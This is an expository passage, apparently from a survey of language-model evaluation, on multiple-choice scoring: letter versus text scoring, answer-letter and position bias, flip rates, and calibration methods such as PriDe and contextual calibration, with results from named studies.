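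On 100 OpenBookQA questions, Codex and the largest InstructGPT model (GPT-3 trained to follow instructions) were far more consistent than the other models. GPT-3 was about half as consistent, and GPT-2 scored close to 25 percent. Whether letter scoring helped or hurt depended on binding. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 57.4 percent on OpenBookQA with the best form of text scoring and 41.4 percent with letter scoring. Codex, which was built from GPT-3, got 65.6 percent with text scoring and 83.0 percent with letter scoring.

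Robinson and colleagues then ran Codex on 20 datasets in a 2022 experiment that did much to make letter scoring accepted. Letters beat text on all but 4 of the datasets, by 9.7 points on average with worked examples in the prompt. The method favored text scoring, because for each dataset they used whichever of three normalizations did best on the test questions. The largest gap, 44 points, was on Cosmos QA, a reading benchmark whose options contain irregular spaces, so it probably has more to do with formatting than with reasoning. The four exceptions were PIQA, AG News, RiddleSense and Winogrande. The last three mostly have short answers, often a single word, so wording and length do little to distort text scoring.

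### Why weaker models do better with text scoring

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text and not yet to follow instructions. Scoring a candidate answer's text relies directly on that training, while answering with a letter relies on a convention the model has to learn from exam-like material in its training data.

Gu and colleagues compared the two scoring methods during the training of OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with about seven billion parameters. On MMLU exam questions, text scoring gave a useful signal early on, while letter scoring stayed at chance. After about 400 billion training tokens, the letter score began to rise, and it then overtook the text score, which leveled off. Until then, an evaluator who looked only at letter scores would have concluded that the model had learned nothing about the subjects.

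The same pattern appears across fully trained models. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest 8 of the 15 models scored near chance when scored on the option letter and clearly above chance when scored on the answer text. Llama3-70B, the strongest, scored 93.7 percent with letters and 69.0 percent with text. Text scoring can hide differences between good models. Hugging Face's leaderboard used text scoring for ARC-Challenge and listed Llama2-13B at 59.4 percent and Llama3-8B at 60.2 percent. Meta used letter scoring and reported 67.6 and 78.6 percent for the same two models.

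Gu and colleagues run both formats for every model and benchmark and keep the better result. This is sensible when a model may not have learned the letter convention, but the reported number then reflects both knowledge of the subject and familiarity with the format. Stronger models don't always score higher with letters. On HellaSwag, the strongest models' letter scores only caught up with their text scores.

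### How a model arrives at the letter

Researchers can also look for binding inside a model. A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, it holds a hidden state for every token, a list of numbers that the next layer updates. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The final hidden state of the last token determines the logits.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used activation patching to find the layer at which the choice of letter is settled. They took a question that the model answers correctly and made two versions, one with the right answer at A and one with it at B. They ran both and saved the hidden states of the B version. Then they ran the A version again, replacing the hidden state of the last token at one layer with the saved one, and checked whether the output changed to "B".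 Repeating this for each layer shows where the decisive information is.

In OLMo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the swap had almost no effect before layer 22, had a small effect at layers 22 and 23, and changed the answer at layer 24. The attention heads produced the effect in these layers. Wiegreffe and colleagues also applied the model's final output step to intermediate hidden states, to see which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. The probability of the chosen letter rose most at layers 26 and 29. So the model selects an answer first and turns that choice into a probability for a particular letter a few layers later. The critical layers were nearly the same for exam questions, HellaSwag and a simple copying test, even though the model's accuracy on them differed a lot.

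A simple test isolates binding, the ability to link an answer to its letter. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what color corn is, and lists four colors with letters. Every model in the study could write "yellow" when asked without options, so a wrong letter reflects a failure to link the answer to its letter rather than a failure to find it. Many models scored perfectly or nearly so, but some small ones did not.

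The researchers also replaced A, B, C and D with unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X. OLMo 7B Instruct and a small Qwen model sometimes raised the logits of A to D first, although those letters were not in the prompt, and switched to the listed labels only in a late layer. This suggests that the habit of answering with the usual letters is partly separate from reading the list. Activation patching requires questions that the model gets right in both versions, so these results don't show what happens when it answers incorrectly.

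### The right answer inside, the wrong letter outside

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) is about models' wrong answers. The researchers trained two linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. One probe learned to predict the correct option, and the other learned to predict the option the model would choose. If a probe finds the right option when the model outputs a wrong one, the hidden state contained the information but the model did not use it.

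| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B: model | Probe | Llama 3.1 8B: model | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8 | 80.1 | 56.7 | 76.3 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 83.2 | 92.5 | 59.9 | 89.1 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 47.8 | 50.3 | 32.6 | 36.6 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 65.2 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9 | 90.9 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

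The gap between a model's score and its probe's score is about 20 points on TruthfulQA and close to zero on tests of knowledge. It shrinks somewhat in larger models but doesn't disappear. Qwen3 14B scored 71.6 percent on TruthfulQA, and its probe scored 85.8 percent.

Park and colleagues also intervened in the models with a method called KAPPA, which makes the smallest change to the hidden state that gets the second probe's scores to match the first's. In effect, it moves the model's choice toward the option that the first probe predicts is correct. Applied at six layers, it raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7 to 73.5 percent and Qwen's from 58.8 to 64.1 percent.

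They conclude that many errors on multiple-choice questions come from a failure to use knowledge the model has. But the first probe was trained on labeled questions from the same benchmark, so it may instead have learned how that benchmark's right answers tend to look. In BBQ, for example, the right answer to about half the questions is "undetermined". Llama chose that option 13 to 27 percent of the time, and the probe chose it 38 to 51 percent of the time. A probe that had learned only that "undetermined" is often right would show much the same improvement. The gap is also largest on benchmarks whose answer keys follow such a pattern and vanishes on tests of plain knowledge, and probes trained on one benchmark mostly did not help on another. Both results fit this explanation.

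Some evidence suggests that the gains extend beyond the benchmark used for training. Probes trained on TruthfulQA increased agreement on BBQ-Age by 5.7 points, even though the two use different labels. When Qwen wrote free answers to TruthfulQA questions with no options shown, applying KAPPA at a single layer raised its accuracy from 41.7 to 44.2 percent, compared with a gain of only 1.8 points on the multiple-choice version. Free answers to arithmetic problems got slightly worse. The experiments show that hidden states contain information that would improve the choice of letter, but it is still unclear how much of that information should be called knowledge.

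### The first token and the written answer

Letter scoring uses the model's probabilities only at the first token of the reply. Instruction-tuned models often begin with words such as "The correct answer is" or "Sure" instead of a letter. The letters may then have tiny probabilities at the first token, and letter scoring picks the most probable one, even though the full reply could have given a different letter.

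*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with written answers and found that the two differ greatly in instruction-tuned models. First-token scores also varied more with prompt format and showed more bias in option selection. The mismatch is worst on sensitive questions, because a model that would refuse to answer still gives one letter the highest probability. *Look at the Text* (2024) found such mismatches in Llama2-7b-Chat, and written answers generally scored higher on MMLU.

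*Look at the Text* also explains how the older practice of ranking options by probability came about. Earlier models such as BERT had an output layer that could only return one of the options, and GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that its free replies were often impossible to interpret. Ranking was the only workable test. It is still reasonable for base models, but for a chat model it measures probabilities that users never see.

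Scoring only the first token also prevents a model from working through the problem before it answers. In experiments by Park and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 47.8 percent on GSM8K when it chose among four answers and 91.6 percent when it wrote its solution freely. The two tests differ in other ways too, but listing the possible answers is unlikely to make the arithmetic harder.

Current practice follows these findings. For base models, *Global PIQA* scores the text of each candidate answer. For instruction-tuned models, it shows the options, lets the model write up to 2,048 tokens, and searches the reply for the chosen answer. *Global PIQA* recommends the second format for most purposes, but the search can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form and count it as wrong.

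Raimondi and colleagues used two formats in one ranking because commercial services often hide the probabilities. They scored open models by the length-normalized probability of each candidate's text, and they showed commercial models the three options and required a single digit between two tags. Qwen3-Coder 30B scored 89.4 percent in the first format and GPT-5 scored 90.6 percent in the second. A change of format can shift a single model's score so much that this 1.2-point difference is very weak evidence about which model is better at mathematics.

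## Bias toward option letters and positions

An ordinary accuracy score can hide a preference for certain option letters. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from scientific papers. It got 84 percent of 50 test questions right, but it answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Fixing an earlier stage, which predicts the relevant papers, did not change these counts, so the lean toward D probably arose when the model chose its answer.

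Counts like these are hard to interpret. The system made only 8 errors, so at least 14 of its 22 D answers were correct, and part of its lean toward D came from the answer key. D was also the last option in every list, so we can't tell from these counts whether the model favors the letter "D" or the last position.

Option bias covers three effects. A letter preference, which many papers call token bias, raises the probability of a particular letter wherever it appears in the list. A position preference favors a particular position, such as first or last, whatever its label. Order sensitivity means the model's answer changes when the order of the options changes. A model that gives two options nearly equal probability can be very order-sensitive without favoring any letter or position overall.

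### Telling letters from positions

In an ordinary list, A always labels the first line, so a researcher has to break that link. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, did so by asking each question in its original form and then in three altered forms. Here they are for the "rarely, really, rally" question, with the answers of two imaginary models that ignore the text entirely:

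| Version | List in the prompt | Model that always answers "A" | Model that always takes the first line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | A. rarely, B. really, C. rally | rarely | rarely |
| Letters reversed, texts in place | C. rarely, B. really, A. rally | rally | rarely |
| Lines reversed, each text keeps its letter | C. rally, B. really, A. rarely | rarely | rally |
| Texts reversed under fixed letters | A. rally, B. really, C. rarely | rally | rally |

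Reversing the letters affects only the model with the letter preference, and reversing the lines affects only the model with the position preference. The last version, which is the usual way to shuffle options, changes both models' answers, so it reveals a bias without showing which kind.

Wei and colleagues reversed either the option letters or the option lines and counted how often a model then chose a different text. On Winogrande, a benchmark with two options per question, LLaMA 2 7B changed 4 percent of its answers when the letters were reversed and 97 percent when the lines were reversed, so it chose almost purely by position. LLaMA 2 13B changed 89 percent when the letters were reversed and 4 percent when the lines were, so it chose almost purely by letter. Both models scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

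In the study's stronger models, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, reversing the lines changed more answers than reversing the letters in 17 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. On MMLU, for example, PaLM 2 changed 16 percent of its answers with the letters reversed, 26 percent with the lines reversed and 32 percent with the ordinary shuffle. Its average accuracy was about 64 percent in all three comparisons, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the changes.

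Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, ran a similar test on models that take images. Each question shows a photo, such as one of a bird, and asks which of four descriptions fits it. The labels run from A down to D in one version and from D down to A in the other, and the right answers are spread about evenly over the letters. On the hardest bird questions, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose "A" nearly three times as often as "A" was right, whether "A" labeled the first option or the last, which shows a preference for the letter itself. With numbers as labels, the model favored "1" in both directions.

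Qwen2.5-VL-3B is harder to classify. On hard questions it chose "D" far too often when D labeled the first line, which looks like a preference for the first position. But the paper's text and figure caption differ on whether the model favored C or A in the normal order, so the pattern could also be a mixture of letter and position bias.

Reversed labels are also an unfamiliar layout, which alone may cause some of the changes. Qwen2.5-VL-3B got every easy dog question right with the normal labels but only 70 to 73 percent with reversed ones. The wrong options in these questions describe unrelated things, such as vehicles or food, so the model probably identified the right text but failed to connect it with its unusual letter.

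### Measuring the bias

A direct way to measure option bias is to move every right answer to the same letter and test the model again. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, did this on MMLU for each of the four letters. These are accuracies in percent:

| Model | Original key | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
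| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 27.0 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 | 30.8 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 | 13.3 |

When every correct answer was placed at option A, llama-30B outscored gpt-3.5-turbo, although it trailed by 14 points with the answers in their original positions. Most of this bias does not show in overall scores when the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoid D, but their ordinary scores were very close to their average scores with the correct answer placed at each of the four letters in turn.

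Researchers mainly use these measures:

| Measure | Definition | Needs the answer key? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy range | Highest minus lowest accuracy when all right answers stand at A, then at B, and so on | Yes |
| Recall spread (RStd) | Standard deviation, across letters, of the accuracy on questions whose right answer has that letter | Yes |
| Flip rate | Share of questions whose chosen text changes when the options change places | No |
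| Pooled SD | Standard deviation, across letters, of each letter's share of all answers | No |

For llama-30B, the four accuracies in the table above average 53.4, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points. Zheng and colleagues normally compute the recall spread with the options in their original order, assuming that the positions of the right answers in the benchmark are random.

They used this measure to look for the source of the bias. On MMLU, gpt-3.5-turbo had a recall spread of 5.5 points with the normal list, 5.1 with the letters in random order and 1.0 with no letters. They concluded that letter preference is one main cause. Without letters, however, the model had to write out the text of an option, so the drop may not be due to letters alone. llama-30B and falcon-40B kept a clear bias without letters. The bias of llama-2-13B and llama-2-70B grew slightly on two benchmarks when the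 letters were removed, which suggests that their letter and position preferences had partly canceled out.

This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 reacted more to the order of the lines than to the letters. The two groups used different versions of GPT-3.5 and different measures. Zheng and colleagues measured how much accuracy varied across the letters. Wei and colleagues counted changed answers, and a model can change many answers without favoring any letter.

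### One score, two factors

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, work out exactly how these two quantities relate. They use cyclic permutation, asking each question once per rotation of its options so that every option appears once at each letter. A question with four options therefore gets four answers.

One example asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. A model that always chooses "heat" answers A, B, C and D once each as the options rotate. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, answered A every time, choosing "heat", "electrical", "solar" and "light" in turn. Only questions where the model's chosen option changes with the order can make the overall letter counts uneven.

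Let F be the flip rate, and let g be the share of the flipping questions' answers that land on a given letter. Questions with stable answers contribute exactly one quarter to each letter. The share f of all answers that land on the letter is therefore:

f = (1 − F) × 1/4 + F × g

Subtracting one quarter from both sides gives f − 1/4 = F × (g − 1/4). Every letter's deviation from an even share shrinks by the same factor F, and so does the standard deviation:

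pooled SD = flip rate × skew

The skew is the standard deviation of g across the letters. Two models can reach the same pooled SD in very different ways:

| | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip rate | .40 | .10 |
| Where flipping answers land (A, B, C, D) | .40, .20, .20, .20 | .85, .05, .05, .05 |
| Skew | .087 | .346 |
| Pooled SD | .035 | .035 |
| Where all answers land (A, B, C, D) | .31, .23, .23, .23 | .31, .23, .23, .23 |

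For model X, the deviations from one quarter are .15 for one option and −.05 for each of the other three. Their squares add up to .03, so the mean square is .0075 and its square root, the skew, is .087. Multiplying the skew by the flip rate of .40 gives .035. For model Y, the deviations are one of .60 and three of −.20, which gives a skew of .346. Multiplying that by the flip rate of .10 also gives .035.

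The two models have identical overall letter counts, so they can't be distinguished by any statistic based on those counts. But model X changes its answer on 40% of questions and model Y on 10%. Accuracy can differ between any two rotations by at most this flip rate, or 40 percentage points for model X and 10 for model Y. The models also need different remedies, because dividing out a letter prior mainly lowers the skew and leaves the flip rate almost unchanged.

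If each right answer appears at every letter, recall spread also splits into a product, the flip rate times the spread of accuracy among the questions that flip. The pooled SD formula likewise requires a balanced set of orderings. With four random orderings per question, the pooled SD typically differed from the product by about a sixth.

Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. The rank correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.95, so more accurate models generally changed their answers less often. The rank correlation between skew and accuracy was only −0.33. Part of the correlation between flip rate and accuracy is arithmetic, because a model that flips on a question must get it wrong in at least one rotation. A model with four options and 90 percent accuracy can therefore flip on at most 40 percent of the questions. This limit disappears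 below 75 percent accuracy, where the correlation was still −0.88.

Testing only the four rotations of four options misses some flips. For the models that Ok and colleagues ran on all 24 orderings, the average flip rate was 47 percent, compared with 38 percent for the rotations, though the models' ranking barely changed. Like the binding score of Robinson and colleagues, the flip rate also does not depend on whether the answers are correct.

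### Why answers flip, and where they land

A small letter preference matters most when two options are close. Suppose a model's letter prior makes A twice as probable as B. If the model favors the right text 9 to 1 on content, the odds are still 9 to 2 when that text is at B, so the model chooses it. If the content odds are only 3 to 2, they become 3 to 4 and the model chooses the wrong text at A. If the two texts trade places, the odds favor the right text 3 to 1, so the model's answer flips with the order. In the radiator example, "heat" got a probability of .44 at B, against .56 for the wrong text at A.

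The evidence fits this account. Ok and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities of the two leading options in the original order. When one flipping question and one stable question were drawn at random, the flipping question had the smaller gap about 85 percent of the time. Among questions that a model got wrong in every rotation, the figure was still 76 percent. These are correlations, and Ok and colleagues don't claim that uncertainty causes the flips. Atabuzzaman and colleagues provide better evidence for a causal link, because they varied how similar the wrong descriptions were to the right one. LLaVA spread its answers evenly when the descriptions were very different and showed its strong preference for "A" only when they were nearly alike.

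When a model is uncertain, its answer can move, and its training data can make it favor particular letters. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a simple rule checks each answer. The paper compares models trained on two-option questions with models trained on ten-option questions, testing both on ten-option questions whose right answers are spread evenly from A to J. After two-option training, a Qwen and a Llama model chose A and B too often. After ten-option training, their choices were close to even, and the models' choices before either training fell in between.

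Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, found something similar when they trained LLaMA 2 on two benchmarks. They moved all correct answers to each letter in turn and averaged the change in accuracy. For the 7B model, accuracy changed by 7.7 points on MMLU, where some answer letters are more common than others in the training set, and by 1.3 points on CommonsenseQA, where they are about equally common. For the 13B model, the changes were 3.8 and 2.8 points. This is weaker evidence, since the two benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty.

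Xue and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to weak binding between option letters and texts. They compared models trained to output only the letter with models trained to output both the letter and the text. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the model that answered more consistently across orderings also had the smaller bias. But a model that chooses the same text in every ordering can't gain or lose accuracy when the right answer moves, so the two measures would tend to move together whatever the cause.

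Training data can't fully explain a model's preference for certain letters. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent favorite letter among models of the same family that differed in size but had the same training data. They suspect that the data interacts with model size and training settings. The examples in a prompt also affect the preference. llama-30B avoided C when the prompt had no worked examples and favored it when there were five.

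When language models write multiple-choice training data, the correct answers can easily end up unevenly spread across the option letters. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had 15 models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where they put the right answer. Llama models favored A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favored B, and Gemini models favored B and C. Almost all the models used D too rarely. Asking for a balanced key helped, especially with reasoning models, but smaller models still had difficulty producing one. Shuffling the options before training avoids the problem, and would do the same for ClozeGER's ranked options.

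Another possible source is preference training, in which a separate reward model scores a language model's replies. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found position bias in all of them, with deviations of 2 to 28 percent across answer positions. They did not test whether language models pick up the bias during preference training.

### How large the effect is in recent models

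Much of the evidence above comes from models from 2023 and 2024. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested newer ones, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion parameters). They put the right answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and reported the range of accuracy across the four positions. The labels always ran in order from A to D, so the range combines letter and position preferences.

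They used four prompts. The model answered directly or reasoned step by step first, and the prompt contained either no examples or five worked ones. These are the ranges in percentage points for English:

| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
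| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less bias. The pattern is weak with direct answers and no examples, where Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4 both had a larger range than Qwen3-8B. Step-by-step reasoning made a clearer difference, cutting the range from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. Zheng and colleagues found that it helped gpt-3.5-turbo little. The recall spread fell from 5.5 to 4.5 points on MMLU and didn't fall on ARC-Challenge.

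The worked examples sometimes made the bias much worse. With five direct-answer examples, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell 56.9 points when the right answer moved from A to B. Li and colleagues suggest that the cause may be an uneven mix of answer letters in the examples. They used one fixed set of direct-answer examples, so other features of that set could also be the cause.

For other languages, they used translated MMLU questions and the step-by-step prompt without examples:

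| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

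Each language other than English has only 1,425 questions. At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error is about one point, so ranges of two or three points may be mostly chance. The largest ranges are too big for that. Qwen3-32B had a range of 29.5 points in Arabic but at most 3.7 in the other languages, and GPT-5.2 had a range of 20.8 points in Chinese. Li and colleagues don't explain these outliers. Their scoring requires the label in the reply to match the key exactly, so a formatting problem that affects one label more than the others could contribute.

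They also conclude that thinking models, which reason at length before answering, are "nearly immune to position bias". The evidence is narrow. On multiple-choice questions, they tested the thinking mode only in DeepSeek-V3.2, where it reduced the bias, and in DeepSeek-V4, which already had little bias. They ran GPT-5.2 without its thinking mode, so its results of 20.8 points in Chinese and 8.1 points in English with five worked examples don't contradict the claim. Those results do show that a large, recent model can still have a substantial bias when it reasons only briefly.

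Ok and colleagues tested three newer OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions, asking for a one-letter reply under four rotations of the answer options. GPT-6 Luna changed its answer on 34 percent of the questions, GPT-5.6 Terra on 12 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol on 4 percent. Because these models can also give different answers to the same prompt, Ok and colleagues asked the original version twice. For GPT-6.1 Sol, replies to the same prompt differed on 1.7 percent of the questions, and replies to two different orderings differed on 1.6 percent. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 6.2 and 6.7 percent. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often when the options moved, on 21 percent of the questions against 17 percent for the repeated prompt. None of the three models showed a detectable lean toward a letter. Without repeating the unchanged prompt, an evaluator who counts changed answers in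 models like these can't separate option bias from ordinary variation between replies.

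## How logit calibration removes the letter preference

Asking a model to be fair does not remove option bias. When Zheng and colleagues told gpt-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias, its recall spread on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points. A correction has to change the prompts or the probabilities. The most direct correction is to ask each question with its options in several orders and combine the answers. Logit calibration takes less compute, because it estimates the letter prior from a small sample of questions and divides the answer probabilities on the remaining questions by that prior.

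### Averaging over orderings

Suppose a question asks which planet has the shortest year and lists Venus at A, Mars at B and Mercury at C. A model that leans toward A might give these probabilities (the figures are invented) for the original list and its two rotations:

| Order | A | B | C | Model's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Venus .500 | Mars .300 | Mercury .200 | Venus |
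| First rotation | Mars .611 | Mercury .283 | Venus .106 | Mars |
| Second rotation | Mercury .673 | Venus .175 | Mars .151 | Mercury |

The model answers A every time. Averaging by planet instead of by letter gives Venus .260, Mars .354 and Mercury .385, so the answer becomes Mercury. Each planet is option A once, so the advantage of that letter evens out.

Rotations take n runs of the model for n options. A more thorough version uses every possible ordering, which takes n! runs, or 24 for four options and 120 for five. Zheng and colleagues did not run every ordering on CommonsenseQA, which has five options, because it required too much computation. They also tried other sets of n orderings in which each option's text appears once under each letter, and these worked about as well as the rotations.

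Across 20 models, averaging over rotations cut the recall spread on MMLU by 8.7 points on average and raised accuracy by 4.9 points. On CommonsenseQA, it cut the spread by 11.2 points and raised accuracy by 7.9. But an evaluation then takes four or five times as much compute.

### Estimating the letter prior once

Zheng and colleagues designed PriDe (for "debiasing with prior estimation") to avoid most of that cost. It rests on a simple model of how the letter probabilities arise:

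p(letter) = prior(letter) × content(text behind the letter) / Z

The content term is the probability the model would give the text if letters had no influence, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula assumes that the content term does not depend on the order of the options and that the prior does not depend on which text is in which position. In an ordinary list A is always first, so the prior covers both the letter preference and the position preference, and PriDe does not need to separate them.

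Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(letter) = log prior(letter) + log content(text) − log Z

When we average the log probabilities over the rotations, the content terms of Venus, Mars and Mercury each appear once for every letter. They therefore contribute the same amount to each letter's average, as does Z, so only the prior differs between letters. We can recover the prior by raising e to these averages and rescaling the results to sum to one, without knowing the right answer.

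In the planet example, averaging the logarithms is the same as multiplying a letter's three probabilities and taking the cube root. For A, the cube root of .500 × .611 × .673 is .590. B gets .246 and C gets .148. After rescaling, the prior is .60 for A, .25 for B and .15 for C.

Zheng and colleagues do this for a random 5 percent of the questions and average the resulting priors. The model answers the remaining 95 percent only once, in the original order, and a program divides each letter's probability by the average prior. With four options this takes .05 × 4 + .95 × 1 = 1.15 runs per question instead of 4. For the planet question, the division goes like this:

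| | A (Venus) | B (Mars) | C (Mercury) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's output | .50 | .30 | .20 |
| Letter prior | .60 | .25 | .15 |
| Output divided by prior | .83 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled to sum to one | .25 | .36 | .40 |

The choice moves from A to C. Adding the negative logarithm of each letter's prior to its logit (0.51 for A, 1.39 for B and 1.90 for C) gives the same result.

These are results on MMLU for four of the 20 models, with the recall spread first and the accuracy second:

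| Model | Uncorrected | PriDe (1.15 runs) | Rotation average (4 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| llama-2-7B | 23.0 / 35.8 | 5.5 / 40.2 | 6.1 / 46.6 |
| llama-30B | 8.5 / 53.1 | 3.6 / 54.0 | 3.2 / 57.2 |
| llama-2-70B | 4.1 / 64.0 | 5.7 / 64.3 | 2.5 / 66.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 5.5 / 67.2 | 2.8 / 68.0 | 1.1 / 69.8 |

PriDe removes most of a large bias with little extra compute. It can make a small bias worse, as with llama-2-70B, whose spread grew. It also raises MMLU accuracy by only 1.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the rotation average.

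The changed answers explain the difference in accuracy. PriDe changed 11.8 percent of llama-30B's answers. Of those, 31 percent went from wrong to right, 25 percent from right to wrong and 43 percent from one wrong answer to another. The rotation average changed 24.6 percent, and 41 percent of those went from wrong to right. PriDe mostly affects questions where the model had low confidence, and the new answer is usually the model's second choice. The rotation average also changes confident answers. Zheng and colleagues compare the rotation average to pooling several experts, since the model processes each question four times.

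The prior is fairly easy to estimate, and it hardly changed when they used between 2 and 20 percent of the questions. A prior estimated on one of MMLU's four subject areas also reduced the bias in the others and on ARC-Challenge, although accuracy dropped slightly when the subjects were very different. They advise re-estimating the prior when the questions change.

### When A really is right more often

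The division treats every letter as equally likely to be the right answer. This is correct for a benchmark with a random answer key, but elsewhere it can discard useful information.

Suppose the planet quiz's writer puts the right answer at A half the time, at B 30 percent of the time and at C 20 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, we should then multiply the calibrated probabilities by these rates. The products are .25 × .50, .36 × .30 and .40 × .20, which rescale to about .40, .35 and .26, so the choice returns to A.

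Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose. Venus is a better guess on this quiz, because the model is unsure about the planets and the position is a real clue. But an evaluator measuring what the model knows about planets should leave the clue out. The true rates also have to come from an answer key, at least for a sample of questions, because a model's raw answers reflect both the key and the model's letter preference.

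ClozeGER, the speech correction system, is a real case. Its option A comes from the top-ranked transcript and is usually right. Hu and colleagues list how often each letter is right in the training questions and what letter prior the trained model has, in percent:

| Test set | A is right | Prior for A | B is right | Prior for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business news (WSJ) | 75.5 | 95.7 | 10.3 | 2.9 |
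| Lectures (TED-LIUM3) | 75.2 | 98.1 | 10.3 | 1.6 |
| Flight queries (ATIS) | 78.4 | 82.8 | 10.1 | 8.7 |

On business news, the model favors A much more than the answer key justifies. With division by the full prior, A beats B only if the model makes it at least 33 times as probable (95.7 / 2.9). Multiplying the true rates back in lowers that threshold to about 4.5. On flight queries, the model has learned the true rates almost exactly. Full division sets the threshold at 9.5 there, and multiplying the true rates back in lowers it to about 1.2, which is almost no correction.

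Hu and colleagues divided by the full prior, and the share of blanks filled correctly rose on all nine test sets. The gains on business news and lectures fit the large gap there between the prior and the true rate. It isn't clear why accuracy also rose on the flight queries. The prior may describe the model's behavior on ranked lists poorly because it was measured on rotated lists, which did not appear in training.

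### Priors from empty prompts and from real inputs

The idea of dividing out a prior is older than PriDe and comes from text classification. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few labeled examples, such as film reviews marked "Positive" or "Negative", and asked it to label a new one. With a small version of GPT-3 and the same four examples, accuracy ranged from 54.3 to 93.4 percent depending only on the order of the examples. The model favored labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, and labels that were common words in the training text.

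These preferences usually just shifted all the probabilities in one direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 labeled far too many reviews positive, but raising the threshold for "Positive" from .50 to .68 gave 94 percent accuracy.

Their correction, contextual calibration, measures the shift with an input that has no content. For one prompt with two examples, they replaced the new review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label .50, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" .618 and "Negative" .382. They then divide each later prediction by these values. If the model gives "Positive" .60 and "Negative" .40 for a real review, the results are .60 / .618 = .97 and .40 / .382 = 1.05, so the predicted label changes to "Negative". In practice, Zhao and colleagues average over three content-free inputs.

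An input with no words may poorly represent a task's inputs. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) introduces domain-context calibration, which averages the model's label probabilities over many strings of random words. The words are drawn from the task's own unlabeled texts, and each string is as long as a typical input.

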